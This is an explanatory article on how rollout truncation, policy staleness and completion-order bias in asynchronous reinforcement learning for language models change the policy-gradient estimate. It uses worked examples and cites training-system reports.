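# How rollout truncation and policy staleness in asynchronous reinforcement learning shape what language models learn

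## How does a model learn from its own answers when writing and training run at the same time?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Large language models go through this training after they have learned to predict text from a large corpus. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and work with software tools, where a program can check the result. The model learns from answers it writes itself rather than from a fixed set of examples, and it has to keep writing new ones because every update changes the model.

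That means writing uses a lot of machine time, and a few very long answers make it worse because a whole cluster of processors can end up waiting for them. Engineers therefore cut long answers off, train on whichever answers finish first, or let training run ahead of the copies of the model that do the writing. These shortcuts save machine time but alter the data the model learns from, so they could change what it learns, including how long it reasons before answering.

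### One step of training

Take a mathematics problem with a known answer. The problem is the prompt, $x$. The policy, which is the field's name for the model in training, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The computer draws tokens from those probabilities one at a time until the answer ends. One complete attempt, with its reasoning, any tool calls and the final answer, is a rollout, $y$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

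$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens in order. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

A checker compares the final answer with the known one and returns a reward $R(x,y)$, commonly 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training tries to raise $J(\theta)$, the average reward over prompts and over the rollouts that the policy writes for them. The direction in which to move the weights is the policy gradient, which Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, give in this form, here with the average over prompts folded in:

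$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change in weights that makes rollout $y$ more probable, and the reward sets how far to go in that direction. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and its subscript specifies that the average is over rollouts the current policy writes, in proportion to how often it writes them.

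Used raw, this gradient is very noisy. The usual cure is a baseline, a number to subtract from every reward for the same prompt. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on the rollout in question, subtracting it leaves the average gradient alone, because the pushes $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ cancel out over the policy's own rollouts. Some algorithms train a second network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most widely adopted algorithm according to Qin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Seer*, gets it more cheaply. The policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt, typically 8 to 16, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey, write the resulting advantage of rollout $i$ as

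$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $G$ rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The mean includes the rollout's own reward, so it isn't quite an independent baseline. Before the division by $\sigma$, this shrinks the average gradient by a factor of $1-1/G$ but doesn't turn it.)

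Suppose two of eight rollouts are right. Then $\mu=0.25$ and $\sigma\approx0.43$, so each right rollout has an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. If six of the eight are right, each right rollout has an advantage of about $+0.58$ and each wrong one about $-1.73$. The rarer outcome therefore carries more weight per rollout. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group despite the computing time spent on it.

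Every token in a rollout gets the rollout's advantage. The trainer (the processors that update the model) calculates how to change the weights to raise or lower each token's probability according to that advantage. It averages these changes over the batch, updates the weights, and sends the new version to the rollout workers, the copies of the model that write the rollouts.

### Why length matters to engineers

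Writing answers takes up most of each training step. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 32 H800 processors, with eight rollouts per prompt. Rollouts took 72% of the time on mathematics, 66% on code, and 71% on tasks graded by a second language model. Updates took 21–23%. Qin and colleagues found that rollouts took 63%, 84% and 87% of the time on three production workloads at Moonshot AI. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) puts the figure above 90%.

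All of these teams were presenting ways to speed up rollouts, so their workloads may well have slower rollouts than is typical. Gholipour and colleagues measured lower shares in their own runs, with 49% on ordinary production-style requests and 58% on a variant with longer reasoning. They attribute the difference from the earlier figures to shorter answers, which seems right because the share was higher when answers were longer.

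Rollout time depends on the spread of answer lengths as well as the average. In the runs of Gao and colleagues, three quarters of the answers were no longer than about 755 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, while the longest reached the limit of 16,000, which was 25 to 32 times the median. At a constant writing speed, three quarters of the rollouts would finish before the longest was 7% complete. Qin and colleagues saw outputs from a few hundred tokens up to 96,000, and in one workload the last few long requests accounted for nearly half of the total rollout time. They also found that rollouts for the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, so length depends largely on the prompt.

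Adding processors does little to shorten the wait for stragglers, because a model has to write each answer one token at a time, in order. A processor is also efficient only when it writes many answers at once. Piché and colleagues found that the output of a 7-billion-parameter model on a single processor grew almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous answers, up to about 128. A processor with only two stragglers left is therefore close to idle until they finish.

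The bluntest remedy is a length cap, which limits the tokens, turns or minutes that a rollout may use in training. Rollout truncation means stopping a rollout when it hits the cap, whether or not it has reached an answer. This can greatly reduce computation. The DeepScaleR project trained a small mathematics model with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then raised it to 16,000 and later 24,000. Gholipour and colleagues report that this took about 3,800 processor-hours, against an estimated 70,000 if the whole run had used the full length. Caps in minutes are common when the model works with tools. In RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system for such tasks, the buffer drops an attempt's whole group if the attempt runs past a time limit.

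### Four arrangements on one clock

The other remedies let the long answer run and change what the rest of the system does in the meantime. Suppose a cluster can write eight rollouts at once, a training batch is eight rollouts, and an update takes two minutes. At minute 0 the cluster starts eight rollouts with version 0 of the weights. Seven take two minutes each, and the eighth takes twelve.

In synchronous training, writing and updating take turns. The trainer waits for all eight rollouts, updates from minute 12 to minute 14, and then distributes version 1. Seven of the eight writing slots are empty for ten minutes, but the trainer updates exactly the policy that wrote the data, as the gradient formula requires. This holds when each batch gets one update. Many systems split a large batch into several updates, and the later ones use slightly old data. Qin and colleagues report that many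 practitioners still prefer synchronous training for its stability and reproducibility.

Training one batch behind lets writing and training overlap. While the workers write the new batch, the trainer updates on the previous one, finishes version 1 at minute 2, and then waits until minute 12. The overlap saves the two minutes of the update but not the trainer's ten minutes of waiting. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes such a system, in which the two processes run in parallel and communicate at the end of each step. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) objects that in such designs all samples in a batch still come from one model version, so the batch isn't ready until its slowest sample is finished.

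Fully asynchronous training has no fixed batch. As soon as a slot finishes a rollout, it starts another. Finished rollouts go into a buffer, and the trainer takes eight from the buffer whenever it is free. If the later prompts all take two minutes, the trainer has its first eight rollouts at minute 4 and completes an update every two minutes from then on. By the time the long rollout ends at minute 12, the trainer has made four updates without it.

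GRPO complicates this a little, because its advantage formula needs every reward in the group. RadixArk's system therefore stores and discards whole groups, and one slow rollout delays the rest of its group. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same problem in its developers' system, where long rollouts kept causing stalls when a new prompt started only after a whole group had finished. The developers now use asynchronous training for nearly all their reinforcement learning tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a logistical benefit, which is that writing and training can more easily run in different data centres if new weights can be sent less often.

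An asynchronous system also needs a rule for rollouts that are unfinished when new weights arrive. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the version that started a rollout finish it, which requires running several versions of the model at once. Alternatively, the system can pause the rollout at an update and have a newer version continue it, which is called a partial rollout. In the toy example, this means version 0 writes the first half of the long answer, up to minute 6, and versions 1, 2 and 3 then write a sixth each.

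Partial rollouts come in several forms. Fu and colleagues interrupt the writing, load the new weights, and recompute the model's stored intermediate results for the text so far. Piché and colleagues pause only long enough to swap the weights. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), this leaves the old model's stored results in place, so even the new tokens depend partly on the old model. *APRIL* (2025) uses partial rollouts without full asynchrony. It starts more rollouts than a step needs and stops writing once enough have finished. It saves the unfinished ones in a buffer and resumes them in the next step before starting new ones.

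The theory assumes a single behaviour policy, meaning that one policy wrote the whole rollout. Fu and colleagues prove that an equivalent single policy exists even when several successive versions of the model wrote the text, as the four versions did here. At each position, this policy uses the probabilities of whichever version was writing there. The correction can then be calculated as usual, provided that the system records each token's probability when the token is written.

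### Counting staleness

In all four arrangements, the long rollout reaches the trainer at minute 12. The arrangements differ in how much the learner policy, the version that the trainer is updating, has changed by then. Staleness measures this change as the number of updates the trainer has made to the learner policy since a rollout, or a token in it, was generated.

| Arrangement | Updates made while the long rollout was in progress | Staleness of its tokens at minute 12 |
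|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 0 | 0 |
| One batch behind | 1 | 1 |
| Fully asynchronous, old weights kept | 4 | 4 |
| Partial rollout under new weights | 4 | 4 at the start, 1 at the end |

A single figure for the last row depends on the definition. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, average over tokens. If version $v_t$ wrote token $t$, the trainer had reached version $c$ when the rollout ended, and the trainer uses the rollout at version $j$, then the rollout's staleness is

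$$\bar k=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j-v_t)=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{while writing}}+\underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{while waiting}}$$

At a steady writing speed, the long rollout has a staleness score of 3, all of it built up during writing. If it then sat in the buffer for one more update, its score would be 4. RadixArk instead counts from the oldest token in the whole group, which gives 4 even without the wait in the buffer.

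The choice matters in practice because most systems limit staleness. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) discards a rollout if its oldest segment is more than three updates old. This rule would discard the long rollout, while a limit of three on average staleness would keep it. Hardware layout also affects staleness. *KnitTrans* (2026) found that, under the same staleness control, staleness was about one update higher when writing and training used separate processors than when they shared one set. If two papers report only that their methods tolerate a staleness of, say, eight, the results are therefore hard to compare.

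Fu and colleagues enforce their ceiling at the other end, by holding back new work. If $N_r$ is the number of rollouts so far, $B$ the batch size, $i$ the current version and $\eta$ the permitted staleness, a new rollout may start only while

$$\lfloor (N_r-1)/B\rfloor\le i+\eta$$

With batches of eight and $\eta=0$, only eight rollouts may start before the first update, which is synchronous training again. With $\eta=4$, forty may.

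### Where a shortcut can enter

What the trainer computes at each update is an estimate of the policy gradient from $N$ rollouts. Leaving aside details that vary between algorithms, it has the form

$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

A shortcut can change this sum in three places, one of which is the list of rollouts from 1 to $N$. The exact gradient averages over everything the policy writes, but the trainer uses only rollouts that finished in time, passed every filter, and were not too old when it reached them. A single batch can also contain rollouts of differing staleness. The convergence analysis in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) assumes that delay makes a rollout staler without affecting which rollouts come back, and it explicitly excludes systems with timeouts or other filters on completion time.

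Truncation also affects the advantage $\hat A_i$. A rollout that stops at the length cap usually contains no final answer for the checker to grade, so whoever designs the training has to decide what reward to give it, if any. Because advantages are computed using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, that decision also changes the advantages of the rollouts in the group that finished normally.

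The last is the weight $w_i$, which is 1 for every rollout in the plain policy gradient. When an older version of the model wrote the text, most systems correct for the mismatch with an importance ratio, which is the text's probability under the learner policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. They limit this ratio when it is too far from 1. Some algorithms also divide a rollout's contribution by its length, so a token in a long answer counts for less than a token in a short one.

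## When does saving time change what is being optimised?

A time-saving shortcut should be judged by whether its estimate of the policy gradient still matches, on average, the gradient of the intended objective. More rollouts will average out noise in the estimate, but if the estimate is biased, they only make it converge on the wrong direction.

A shortcut that doesn't estimate the gradient of the intended objective may estimate the gradient of a different one, which we can write down and judge, or it may follow no objective at all. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) found the latter in an older and very common shortcut, where algorithms leave out a discount factor that the theory calls for. The average update then need not be the gradient of any function, and on some tasks it leads to the worst available policy.

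### The average update when rollouts go missing

Suppose a system keeps rollout $y$ for prompt $x$ with probability $w(x,y)$. The rest time out, hit a cap or grow too old. In the trainer's sum a kept rollout has weight 1 and a lost one weight 0, so on average the weight is $w(x,y)$. The average update is then the selection-weighted gradient

$$g_w=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[w(x,y)\,(R(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

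where $b(x)$ is the baseline. Now fix one prompt. Let $J_x$ be the model's true average reward on it and $\bar w$ the share of its rollouts that survive. The update for that prompt splits into two parts:

$$g_w(x)=\bar w\,\nabla_\theta J_x+\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(w,\;(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big)$$

The first part is the true gradient, scaled down. The second is the bias, which is zero when every answer to the prompt has the same chance of surviving, but generally not when survival depends on something the model can change, such as length.

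Selection also makes the baseline matter. The terms $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ cancel out over all of the policy's rollouts, but over the surviving rollouts they add up to $\nabla_\theta\bar w$, the direction that raises the survival rate. A baseline of $b$ therefore contributes $-b\,\nabla_\theta\bar w$, so a positive baseline pushes the model towards answers that are more likely to get lost.

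*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes the same effect when a trainer caps importance ratios or sets them to zero. Adding a constant to every reward then changes the average update, even though it doesn't change which answers are better. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) states that with capped ratios, a positive baseline makes the policy more deterministic.

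### Losing prompts

If a rollout's survival depends only on its prompt, the bias term is zero for each prompt. The model then learns correctly from each problem but sees a different mix of problems. In the notation of Gholipour and colleagues, a filter that keeps prompts in proportion to $w(x)$ changes the prompt distribution from $d(x)$ to $\tilde d(x)\propto w(x)\,d(x)$.

That changes the objective, but often only mildly, and ordinary GRPO already makes a change of this kind. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) worked out what several algorithms maximise when answers are scored as either right or wrong. If $p$ is the chance of solving a prompt, the plain policy gradient maximises the average of $p$. Training only on right answers comes close to maximising $\log p$. GRPO comes close to maximising $\arcsin\sqrt p$, because it divides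 by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the idealised case of very large groups, a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time gets a weight of 3.3, compared with 2.0 for one it solves half the time.

All three functions increase with $p$, so a model flexible enough to master every prompt reaches the same result whichever one it maximises. In practice, however, all prompts share the same model parameters, and when the model can't master every prompt, the relative emphasis on each one affects what it learns. The model also learns nothing from a prompt that never survives.

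Dropping prompts can help. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, traced GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts whose answers are all wrong. Dropping data is riskier when what gets dropped depends on difficulty. Li and colleagues tried a filter that rejects the oldest rollouts first. Late in training, the filtered run had higher reward than a synchronous run, but its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 39.2%, against 41.1% for the synchronous run. In a separate test with a fixed model, prompts with lower accuracy tended to have older rollouts. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter had made the training data easier, which would explain both the higher reward and the lower benchmark accuracy. High training reward is therefore weak evidence that a filter is harmless.

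Gao and colleagues postpone prompts that produce long answers instead of dropping them. Most of their training rounds are short, and an occasional long round takes the prompts that the short ones set aside. They argue that this only reorders the data, which is true of the prompts. But the short rounds also start 25% more answers per prompt than they need and keep the first to finish. If a prompt needs eight answers, the system starts ten and discards the two slowest. This selects among answers to the same prompt, where the bias term no longer vanishes.

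### Losing answers to the same prompt

*TAILROLL* (2026) argues for stopping slow answers once enough of a prompt's answers have finished to support the group's average, because a slow answer may then add little and still delays the training step. This argument is about noise in the average, and it works if the slow answers resemble the others. If they use a different approach, the average reflects only the fast approach, however many fast answers there are.

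The problem predates language models. *Renewal Bias in Parallel Simulations of Absorbing Processes* (2026) covers simulations that run until they reach an end state. If the analyst keeps only each processor's first run, and only when it finishes before a deadline, the results are biased at any finite deadline. Following every started run to its end removes the bias, however much running times vary.

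A small example shows how much depends on the handling of lost runs. Suppose a model can take a short approach that succeeds 50% of the time or a long one that succeeds 70% of the time, and it chooses each half the time. The system loses 40% of the long runs, regardless of whether they would have succeeded. Define the push towards the long approach as its average weighted advantage minus that of the short one:

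$$\Delta=w_L(p_L-b)-w_S(p_S-b)$$

Here $p_L$ and $p_S$ are the success rates of the long and short approaches, and $w_L$ and $w_S$ are their survival rates. If no rollouts are lost, both survival rates are 1, the baseline cancels, and the push is $0.7-0.5=0.20$.

In this example, 100 rollouts start, 50 short and 50 long. All the short ones finish, and 25 are correct. Only 30 of the long ones finish, and 21 of those are correct. There are three obvious ways to treat the 20 unfinished rollouts.

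The trainer can drop the missing runs and compute the baseline from the remaining runs, which gives $46/80=0.575$. The long approach then has a weighted advantage of $0.6\times(0.7-0.575)=0.075$ and the short one has $0.5-0.575=-0.075$, so the push is 0.15. The trainer can instead count the missing runs as failures in the baseline but mask them, which leaves them out of the update. The baseline then falls to $46/100=0.46$ and the push to $0.144-0.04=0.104$. A third option is to count them as failures in both the baseline and the update. Every run then has full weight, but the long approach appears to succeed only 42% of the time, so the push is $0.42-0.50=-0.08$.

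| Treatment of lost runs | Baseline | Push towards long | Share of long runs lost before the push reverses | Push if every lost run would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None lost | 0.60 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Dropped, baseline from survivors | 0.575 | 0.15 | never | 0 |
| Failures in the baseline, then masked | 0.46 | 0.10 | about 63% | −0.04 |
| Failures throughout | 0.46 | −0.08 | about 29% | −0.20 |

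(The figures are averages over large groups. They leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the push but not its sign.)

Only the last treatment, which counts lost runs as failures, reverses the preference at a 40% loss. The difference grows over training. Under the first two treatments, updates favour the long approach at every mix of the two approaches, so the model learns more slowly but still ends up using the long approach all the time and succeeding 70% of the time. Under the last treatment, the model drifts to the short approach and a 50% success rate.

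The survivors' baseline is safer here because it lies between the two approaches' true success rates, as long as runs are lost independently of whether they would succeed. The better approach then always has a positive advantage and the worse one a negative advantage. The baseline that includes failures can fall below both rates, as it does here, giving both approaches a positive advantage. But the long approach's advantage counts only for the runs that survive, so once the system loses more than about 63% of them, the short approach is reinforced more strongly.

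The last column drops the assumption that losses are unrelated to success. If all 20 lost runs would have succeeded, the surviving long runs succeed 15 times out of 30. This matches the short approach's 50%, so the preference vanishes even with the survivors' baseline. The error can also go the other way. If the lost runs were all 15 of the long failures and 5 of the successes, every surviving long run would succeed and the push would be 0.375, almost double the true one. A trainer who sees only the surviving runs can't tell these cases apart, so someone has to let a sample of stragglers finish and check the results.

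Discarding whole groups doesn't avoid the problem. RadixArk's system drops a group when one attempt times out. Under a rule like this, a group of eight in the example survives only if none of its runs is lost. The surviving groups contain short and long runs in a ratio of five to three, the same ratio as when only the lost runs are dropped. The rule also keeps only $0.8^8\approx17\%$ of this prompt's groups, while a prompt that loses 5% of its runs keeps 66% of its groups. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that discards a group unless more than half of its rollouts remain valid. If it keeps the group, it copies valid rollouts to restore the group's size. The copies come from the surviving runs, so the average update is close to that of dropping the lost runs and using a survivors' baseline.

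### What each treatment optimises

Let $A$ be the probability that a rollout is correct and survives, so that $A/\bar w$ is the success rate among survivors. If each answer's chance of survival stays fixed during training, the three treatments optimise three different objectives.

Counting lost runs as failures gives the gradient of $A$, which is a sensible objective if users will face the same limit. If 40% of long runs will also time out in use, the short approach succeeds 50% of the time and the long approach 42%, so the reversal is correct. The reversal is a mistake only if the limit exists to save training time.

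Dropping them with a survivors' baseline gives the direction of a different gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\frac{A}{\bar w}=\frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[w\Big(R-\frac{A}{\bar w}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\Big]$$

This objective trains the model to be right when it finishes, but not to finish, because it doesn't penalise answers that run out of time.

For a single prompt, the mixed treatment moves the model in the direction that raises $A\,e^{-\bar w}$, which rewards the model for correct, completed answers but also for losing rollouts. Across several prompts, the update is generally not the gradient of any function, the situation Nota and Thomas warned about. This does no damage in the example, but it leaves the designer without an objective that could be used to predict where training will settle.

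Even these descriptions are idealised when the system keeps whichever answers finish first. If it keeps the first eight of ten, an answer's chance of being kept depends on how quickly the others finish, and that changes as the model learns.

### Undoing the selection

If each rollout's chance of survival is known, the trainer can correct for the lost rollouts by dividing each survivor's contribution by that chance. In the example, weighting the surviving long runs by $1/0.6$ restores the push of 0.20 with any fixed baseline. *PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) uses this correction to save work in the update. Its method generates and scores the whole rollout, then draws a random cutoff and updates the model only on the tokens before it. The method sets the probability $\xi_t$ that token $t$ survives, so it can multiply that token's contribution by $1/\xi_t$. On average this gives the full update,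 with added noise.

The noise can be severe for long answers. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) considers training where a teacher model grades every token, so an unfinished rollout is still useful. If the stopping point is equally likely to fall anywhere up to the maximum length $L$, the last token is kept with probability $1/L$ and needs a weight of $L$, which is 16,000 for a maximum of 16,000 tokens. The paper proposes rounding each stopping point up to the end of a block. With blocks of 1,000 tokens, the largest weight would fall to 16.

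This correction isn't available for most of the losses at issue here. Under a hard length cap, no answer longer than the cap survives, so there is none to reweight. With a timeout, the chance of survival is positive but unknown, and it may depend on whether the run would have succeeded. If every lost run would have been right, weighting all surviving long runs by $1/0.6$ would leave the push at zero. The trainer would have to weight the right ones by $7/3$ and the wrong ones by 1, and those weights can't be computed without seeing how the lost runs would have ended.

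*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that weights must meet a strict condition if a weighted update is to leave the best policy unchanged once training has reached it. For answers whose reward differs from the baseline, the weight must be proportional to the answer's probability under the best policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The constant of proportionality may differ between prompts but not between answers to the same prompt. It can therefore absorb a survival rate that depends only on the prompt, but generally not one that depends on the answer.

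A second route subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model strays from a reference model, and uses the average penalised reward as the baseline. At the best policy under this penalty, every answer has an advantage of zero, so it doesn't matter which answers go missing. This protects only the end point of training, and only if the model is flexible enough to reach it and the trainer scores the remaining answers accurately. Li and colleagues switched the penalty off in their runs, so this protection didn't apply.

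### Three kinds of assurance

Papers on faster training often state that a method preserves quality. Gholipour and colleagues separate three claims that can stand behind such a statement.

The strongest claim about a time-saving method is that it preserves the intended objective exactly, which requires proof that the altered process still samples from the target policy. In speculative decoding, for example, a faster draft model proposes several tokens and the full model keeps only those consistent with what it would have sampled itself. In its exact form, this speeds up generation without changing the distribution of answers.

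A weaker claim is that a method gives an unbiased estimate of a changed objective. This can be true of training with a length cap, or of filtering prompts with known weights. Gholipour and colleagues also put corrected staleness in this category, but whether it belongs there depends on the correction. Han and Hu show that using one importance ratio for the whole answer recovers the original gradient, while using a separate ratio for each token estimates a substitute for it.

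The weakest claim is that quality held up in the experiments. Most results on filtering and selecting rollouts support only this claim. They show that a method worked for certain models and tasks, but a benchmark average can stay level while the model shifts from one approach to another. Evidence about learning is also thin for asynchronous training. Of the 17 methods in the survey that overlap rollout generation with training, 15 have a reported speedup but no figure for how much rollout work they need to reach a given quality.

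ESPO, a method that Gholipour and colleagues discuss, stops a rollout early when signals from the model suggest it is going wrong, and counts it as a failure. This cut the number of tokens by more than 20%, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was 46.28%. As a control, the developers stopped rollouts at random at the same rate. Accuracy was then 42.4%, so the benefit came from which rollouts ESPO stopped and not just from stopping some early. They also measured how often ESPO stopped a rollout that would have succeeded, and the rate was 2.7%. ESPO is the only early-stopping method in the survey with such a figure.

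## Do quick answers crowd out slow ones in the training data?

An asynchronous system can skew its training data even if it doesn't filter or lose any rollouts, because the trainer takes whatever has finished, and quick rollouts finish first. How long this completion-order bias lasts depends on what the system does with the slow rollouts in the meantime.

### Why the first batches are all short

Suppose a cluster has 110 slots for generating rollouts. Half the tasks it starts take one minute and half take ten, and each slot starts a new task as soon as it finishes the old one. The trainer takes finished rollouts in batches of 55, in order of arrival.

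At minute 0 the cluster starts 55 short tasks and 55 long ones. At minute 1 the short ones finish and fill the first batch. The cluster starts new tasks in the free slots, half of them long, so about 27 short rollouts arrive at minute 2, about 14 at minute 3, and so on. These short rollouts make up the second batch, and by minute 9 long tasks occupy almost every slot. At minute 10 the 55 original long tasks finish together and fill the third batch.

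| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of short rollouts | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 69% | 79% | 18% | 46% |

The swings continue for a while because long tasks that start together also finish together. As the starting times spread out, the swings fade and the batches settle at half short and half long, with ten rollouts of each type finishing every minute, even though long tasks occupy 100 of the 110 slots. Every task that starts eventually reaches the trainer, so each type has to arrive at the same rate it starts.

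The match is only approximate in a real run. If the model's answers are getting longer, the rollouts arriving now reflect an earlier mix with shorter answers. Some rollouts are also unfinished when training stops. In the example, about 100 long and 10 short rollouts would be unfinished, so a run that launched 5,000 of each would lose about 2% of the long ones and 0.2% of the short ones.

A skew that lasts only for the first few batches hardly changes which tasks the model trains on over the whole run, but it does change their order. The first updates come entirely from tasks with short answers, and by the time the long rollouts arrive, the model already differs from the version that generated them.

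GRPO needs whole groups, so a prompt's answers can't be used for training until the slowest one finishes. But answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths. *APRIL* reports a standard deviation in answer length of about 4,000 to 4,500 tokens across a batch. Within a prompt, it was typically below 1,500 tokens with GRPO and below 2,400 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The order in which answers finish therefore depends mostly on differences between prompts, and less on differences between answers to the same prompt.

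### Smoothing the start

According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, short samples dominated the first batches, and DeepSeek's developers worried that the model would overfit to very short sequences. Their system can discard completed short samples that come back early, until the mix of lengths approaches its steady state.

Their system can also limit how many rollouts from each dataset are in progress at once. The number of rollouts that finish per minute is the number in progress divided by the minutes each one takes. If the two kinds of task in the example had 55 slots each, 55 short rollouts would finish per minute but only 5.5 long ones, so the data would permanently be 91% short rollouts. For equal numbers, the long tasks need ten times as many slots, so these limits correct the skew only if they give slow datasets more slots than quick ones.

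The developers also tried three rules for starting new work. At first they launched several extra batches at the beginning and added a full batch after each training iteration, which caused severe oscillations in the training metrics. The example suggests that this happened because launching tasks in large blocks keeps recreating bunches that would otherwise spread out. Their second rule, which started a new prompt when a whole group had finished, led to the stalls described earlier. The third rule, which they kept, counts finished rollouts from any group and starts the next prompt once the count reaches the number of rollouts that prompt needs. This keeps the number of rollouts in progress nearly constant.

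MiniMax instead controls how the trainer picks up finished rollouts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on models for coding and office tasks, describes two extremes. If the trainer takes rollouts strictly in the order they started, the mix of tasks stays intact, but one slow rollout at the head of the queue delays everything behind it. If it takes whichever rollout finishes first, short and easy tasks fill the early batches and hard ones cluster in later batches. MiniMax links the second approach to oscillating gradients and unstable training.

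Their compromise is windowed FIFO ("first in, first out"). The trainer can take any finished rollout among the next $W$ in the queue, but none beyond them, and the window moves forward only when the trainer has taken the rollout at its head. Setting $W=1$ enforces strict order, while setting $W$ to the queue length $N$ lets the trainer take whatever finishes first. MiniMax uses $W=0.3N$, which the developers say stays close to the original mix while greatly reducing idle time.

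In the example, $0.3N$ is 33. If short and long tasks alternate in the queue, the trainer can take 17 short rollouts at minute 1, but the window then makes it wait nine minutes, until minute 10. Short rollouts make up between 50% and about 65% of its first batch, depending on which finished rollouts it takes next, compared with 100% without the window. Real durations are more varied than one minute or ten, so the wait would usually be less abrupt.

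The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* raises a different concern, that the model may learn a spurious link between length and reward if early batches contain mostly short rollouts. The system therefore generates several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, so that long ones have time to reach the buffer. At each step it sorts the buffer by length, divides it into bins and takes the stalest rollout from each bin, so that fewer expire unused.

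Drawing from length bins makes each batch resemble the buffer, so it helps only if the buffer has the right mix of lengths. In the example, a buffer that opened after collecting two batches' worth of rollouts would still contain almost entirely short ones at minute 9. After three batches' worth, at minute 10, a third of its rollouts would be long. The initial wait has to last longer than the slowest rollouts take, however many rollouts the buffer collects in that time.

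Baidu fixes the order completely when training its ERNIE 5.0 model. The replay buffer assigns each prompt to a particular update when the prompt enters the system, and only that update may use the resulting rollouts. The trainer waits for the slowest rollout in the current batch while the workers write rollouts for later batches. In the example, the first two batches would both be ready at minute 10, and half the rollouts in each would be short and half long. The trainer would wait as long as in synchronous training, but the writing slots would stay busy.

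A less demanding option is to hold only the proportions of the datasets constant. *LoongSage* (2026), a training framework for models that use tools, keeps each data source's share the same in every mini-batch (the part of a batch used for one update). It generates spare rollouts separately for each source, so it can replace a rejected rollout with one from the same source. This prevents a quick dataset from crowding out a slow one, but quick tasks can still arrive before slow ones within a dataset.

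These measures are precautions. The DeepSeek and MiniMax reports describe instability but don't quantify it, and the Solar report describes a risk. None of the three compares a model trained with its length-bias measures to one trained without them. The argument for the measures is based on sound queueing arithmetic and on the developers' experience that training went badly without some control over the order. The effect of the first skewed batches on the finished model is unknown.

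### When the system cancels the slowest runs

Cancelling slow rollouts is a bigger problem than receiving them late, because cancelled rollouts never enter a later batch. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Tencent trained to work in a Linux terminal, where a task can take 300 or more commands. A second network predicts the baseline, so the trainer needs only one attempt per task. To avoid waiting for slow attempts, the scheduler launches 560 for a batch of 512, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest.

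In one step that the team measured, the scheduler cancelled 48 of 561 attempts, or 8.6%. The batch was still full, so the loss didn't appear in the count of completed rollouts. But the cancellations fall on the slowest attempts. They would remove about 17% of the slow attempts if half of those launched were slow, and about 86% if only a tenth were. In the selection-weighted gradient, slow tasks have a survival rate $w$ below 1 at every update. Yang and colleagues point out that shuffling the tasks before launch doesn't help, because the selection happens afterwards.

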